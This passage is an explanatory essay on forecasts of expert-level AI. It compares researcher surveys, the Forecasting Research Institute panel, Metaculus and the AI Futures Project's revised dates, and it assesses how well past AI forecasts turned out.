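Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* reports that Amodei has since moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January, to allow more time for safety and security work, and may delay it further. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, but that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. These decisions are hard to explain as an attempt to attract investors, although a reputation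 for safety also has commercial value.

Anthropic is also testing a rule under which it waits 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to improve AI capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 a month or two apart, so if a wait that long applied to each of them, its researchers would often be using a model that already had a successor. AI could still speed up their work, but each improvement would take longer to contribute to the next.

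## Expert surveys and forecasts, and their track record

No single piece of evidence gives a date for expert-level AI, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give test scores, trials, sales figures and the research speedup at Anthropic, and turn the result into a probability. They do this by surveying large numbers of researchers, questioning a selected panel, collecting predictions online, or building a mathematical model. Their central estimates range from 2027 to 2098, partly because the forecasts are about very different systems.

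### Surveying researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest answers date from December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and it used 1,580 of the responses.

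The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement calls.

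Respondents can disagree sharply even when a survey reports a single combined date. If half of them give HLMI a 95% chance by 2040 and the other half give it 5%, the average is 50%, an estimate that none of them gave.

In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061. It moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the 50% date was already around 2040 to 2050. But that survey asked about a lower bar, AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

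Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. This is strange, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The gap was even larger in 2023, for which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives dates of 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people that year, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ so much, and until someone finds out, neither date deserves much confidence.

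The survey also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Its respondents answered about a year before Karpathy thought coding agents basically worked.

In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still expect a new method to produce AGI soon, although people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away.

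Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). The two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

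### A panel's conditional date

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. The 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers probably took more thought than answers to a quick poll.

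The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

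The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The 2050 date is conditional, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is not 50% but:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The experts' other answers convert in the same way.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
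| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40%.

The panellists are predicting what other panellists will say. That avoids the need for an agreed test of AGI, but it makes the answers easy to misread. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, so an answer of 20% isn't a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported these shares as probabilities, and it revised its launch report after readers objected (see the comments on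 its *Introducing LEAP*).

### Open platforms

Metaculus combines probability forecasts that anyone can submit and later revise. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median was about 50 years away. The article misstates the date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey by seven years, so its figures need some caution, but Metaculus's own question list showed a similar date in July 2026. The median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI".

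The later date is partly because the system has to assemble a model car, which requires robotics. Someone who expects excellent AI lawyers by 2029 but clumsy robots until 2035 could therefore reasonably choose a late date on Metaculus.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

A model makes a forecaster's assumptions explicit, so critics can alter one and see how the predicted date changes. The AI Futures Project has revised its model several times since publishing *AI 2027*.

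The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reported in January that Kokotajlo's own rough estimate was 2030.

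The AI Futures Project reported that by April Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

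On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's earlier median for SAR was about 2030.

They reached these dates by several methods, all of them responding to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

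| Method | What it uses | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Growth in how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit to research from each extra point of ability | July or December 2027 |
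| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop driven by software improvements | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The filtered model runs the existing model with many combinations of assumptions and keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times its usual rate in November 2026. Those runs reach SAR quickly, partly because faster research keeps producing better AI researchers. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the SAR dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had originally kept.

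In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement models showed in METR's November tests and in the Princeton team's trial. Either those tests understate what Anthropic's internal models can do, or the filter selects runs that differ from what actually happened.

### One report and six methods

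In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a 1.7x speedup by November at under 4%. Filtering the model on that speedup means assuming that METR's figure is correct.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose the chance of such a speedup was 4% before the report. Suppose also that METR would report one with 80% probability if it were real, and with 20% probability if it weren't. The chance that the speedup is real then rises to:

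(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

If METR would report a false speedup only 5% of the time, the answer is 40%. Someone who had never trusted the model much would start above 4% and end up above 40%. The forecasters had good reason to distrust the model, since it had already needed several corrections. They say they have looked for what was wrong with it but reached no strong conclusions.

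The other methods provide some support, but they don't amount to six independent confirmations. The research taste method also uses the recent acceleration, the automation levels come from Anthropic's own ratings, and the labour method relies on self-reports, which may be much too high. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the single biggest source behind their change of view. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

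In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing rapid internal progress. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR just found what it hoped to find.

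Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, gave later dates in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June, before METR's report. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that, once AGI arrives, AI would be doing half of those jobs in practice in less than ten years.

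| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Strong professionals outperformed in every non-physical occupation | Late 2050s |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
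| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

Definitions explain some of this spread, since SAR covers only AI research. But Lifland and colleagues expect TED-AI soon after SAR, so they also disagree with the panel about how quickly AI would gain the remaining skills.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd published the broadest recent comparison of AI forecasts with actual events. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

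| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem like a Millennium problem? | About 2054 (AI Impacts respondents) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
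| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment so far | No large effects (most forecasters) | No large effects |

Coding forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

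That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to those AI had already solved. Still, the Institute concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress, and it had found the same error on three older benchmarks.

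Todd identifies a mathematical reason for some of his errors. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who extends the trend in percentage points will predict 12% two years later. But test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer multiply by a constant factor in each period. If the odds double every six months, they rise from 4:96 to 64:96 in two years, for a score of 40%. Forecasters can easily miss how fast the model is improving because the early gains look small.

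Forecasters also expected progress to slow. When the Institute began its spring survey, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies the horizon would double about every seven months, close to the rate before 2024. If it doubled every four months, it would pass six hours by then. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

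The experts predicted an eight-hour horizon in 2030, but even a doubling every seven months would reach it in the second half of 2027. Superforecasters predicted 2028, earlier than the experts, even though they may have expected the slowest progress overall of any group in Todd's review.

### Who chose the questions

Todd's table overrepresents subjects in which AI has improved fastest. Scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks also tend to rise together, so several forecasts that underestimated them may reflect one mistake. A fairer test would score every panel question with a known answer, including those on robotics, science and adoption.

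A different selection of predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by early September, and the site marked one of them correct, a forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Musk's forecast for 2025. But five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

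In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was badly wrong if he meant code across the software industry, but only somewhat early if he meant Anthropic's own. The head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), and the company later reported a figure above 80% for merged code.

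Todd has a stake in the result, because critics accused his 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype, and his review concludes that the article was too cautious. But he also reports errors in both directions, including a forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, roughly twice the current level. The Institute's criticism of its own experts supports his review, since the Institute gains nothing from showing that its panel was wrong. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and coding is therefore strong, though Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain.

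### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

A forecaster can be wrong about a benchmark next year and still be right about AGI in 2050. Superforecasters showed their skill mostly on geopolitical questions that were clearly settled fairly soon. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI correctly. Benchmarks measure the work that is easiest to check, and Naam thinks forecasters did well with the information they had but lacked data on how AI performs in real research.

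The usual reply is that both kinds of forecast depend on the pace of progress. If pace were all that mattered and progress were twice as fast as the panel assumed, the 24 years from 2026 to its conditional median of 2050 would shrink to 12, giving 2038. But the same groups that underestimated progress in mathematics were about right on jobs and output, so higher test scores have not yet brought economic change forward to the same extent.

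Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes progress that was faster and more uneven than its author expected. He had predicted that AI's 50% time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. By contrast, he estimates that the horizon on random tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he doesn't think this gap is growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger and growing gap, though he uses an 80% success rate. On either estimate, the size of a forecaster's error on easily checked tasks is a poor guide to the size of the error on ordinary work.

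The benchmark misses are therefore a good reason to move the latest AGI forecasts earlier, but not by a fixed proportion. They matter more for forecasts of SAR, because coding and mathematics are a larger part of AI research than of professional work in general.

### Shared sources and sudden revisions

Many of the best-known forecasters read and comment on each other's work. Redwood Research, for example, thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments on its post about Anthropic's prediction. If these forecasters share an error, their agreement makes it look well supported. Suppose six forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. The average of their forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent forecasts.

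People may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence, and this group doesn't always agree. Redwood doubted Anthropic's deadline, and thezvi still doubts SAR in 2027. The AI Impacts survey gives some independent support for earlier dates, though not for 2027 in particular, since its respondents come from a much wider field and their forecasts moved earlier before METR's report existed.

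Critics also object that forecasts swing with the latest news. In December the AI Futures Project moved its dates later; in April it moved them earlier, and in November much earlier. Important new information can justify a large change, but repeated reversals are a warning sign. The December and November changes both depended heavily on the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace the researchers, so it has revised that estimate in both directions within a year.

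The large surveys may have the opposite fault, with researchers responding too little to new evidence. The AI Impacts date has moved closer in each of the three surveys since 2016, but revisions should have no predictable direction if forecasters use all the evidence they have. LEAP's panellists have also changed their minds slowly. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times.

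The November forecast will be easier to judge than most others. If Anthropic's next few models show that AI is speeding up progress by 1.3x instead of 1.7x, the AI Futures Project should move its dates back towards 2030. If the speedup keeps growing, the survey respondents and panellists will have to move their forecasts much further towards earlier dates.
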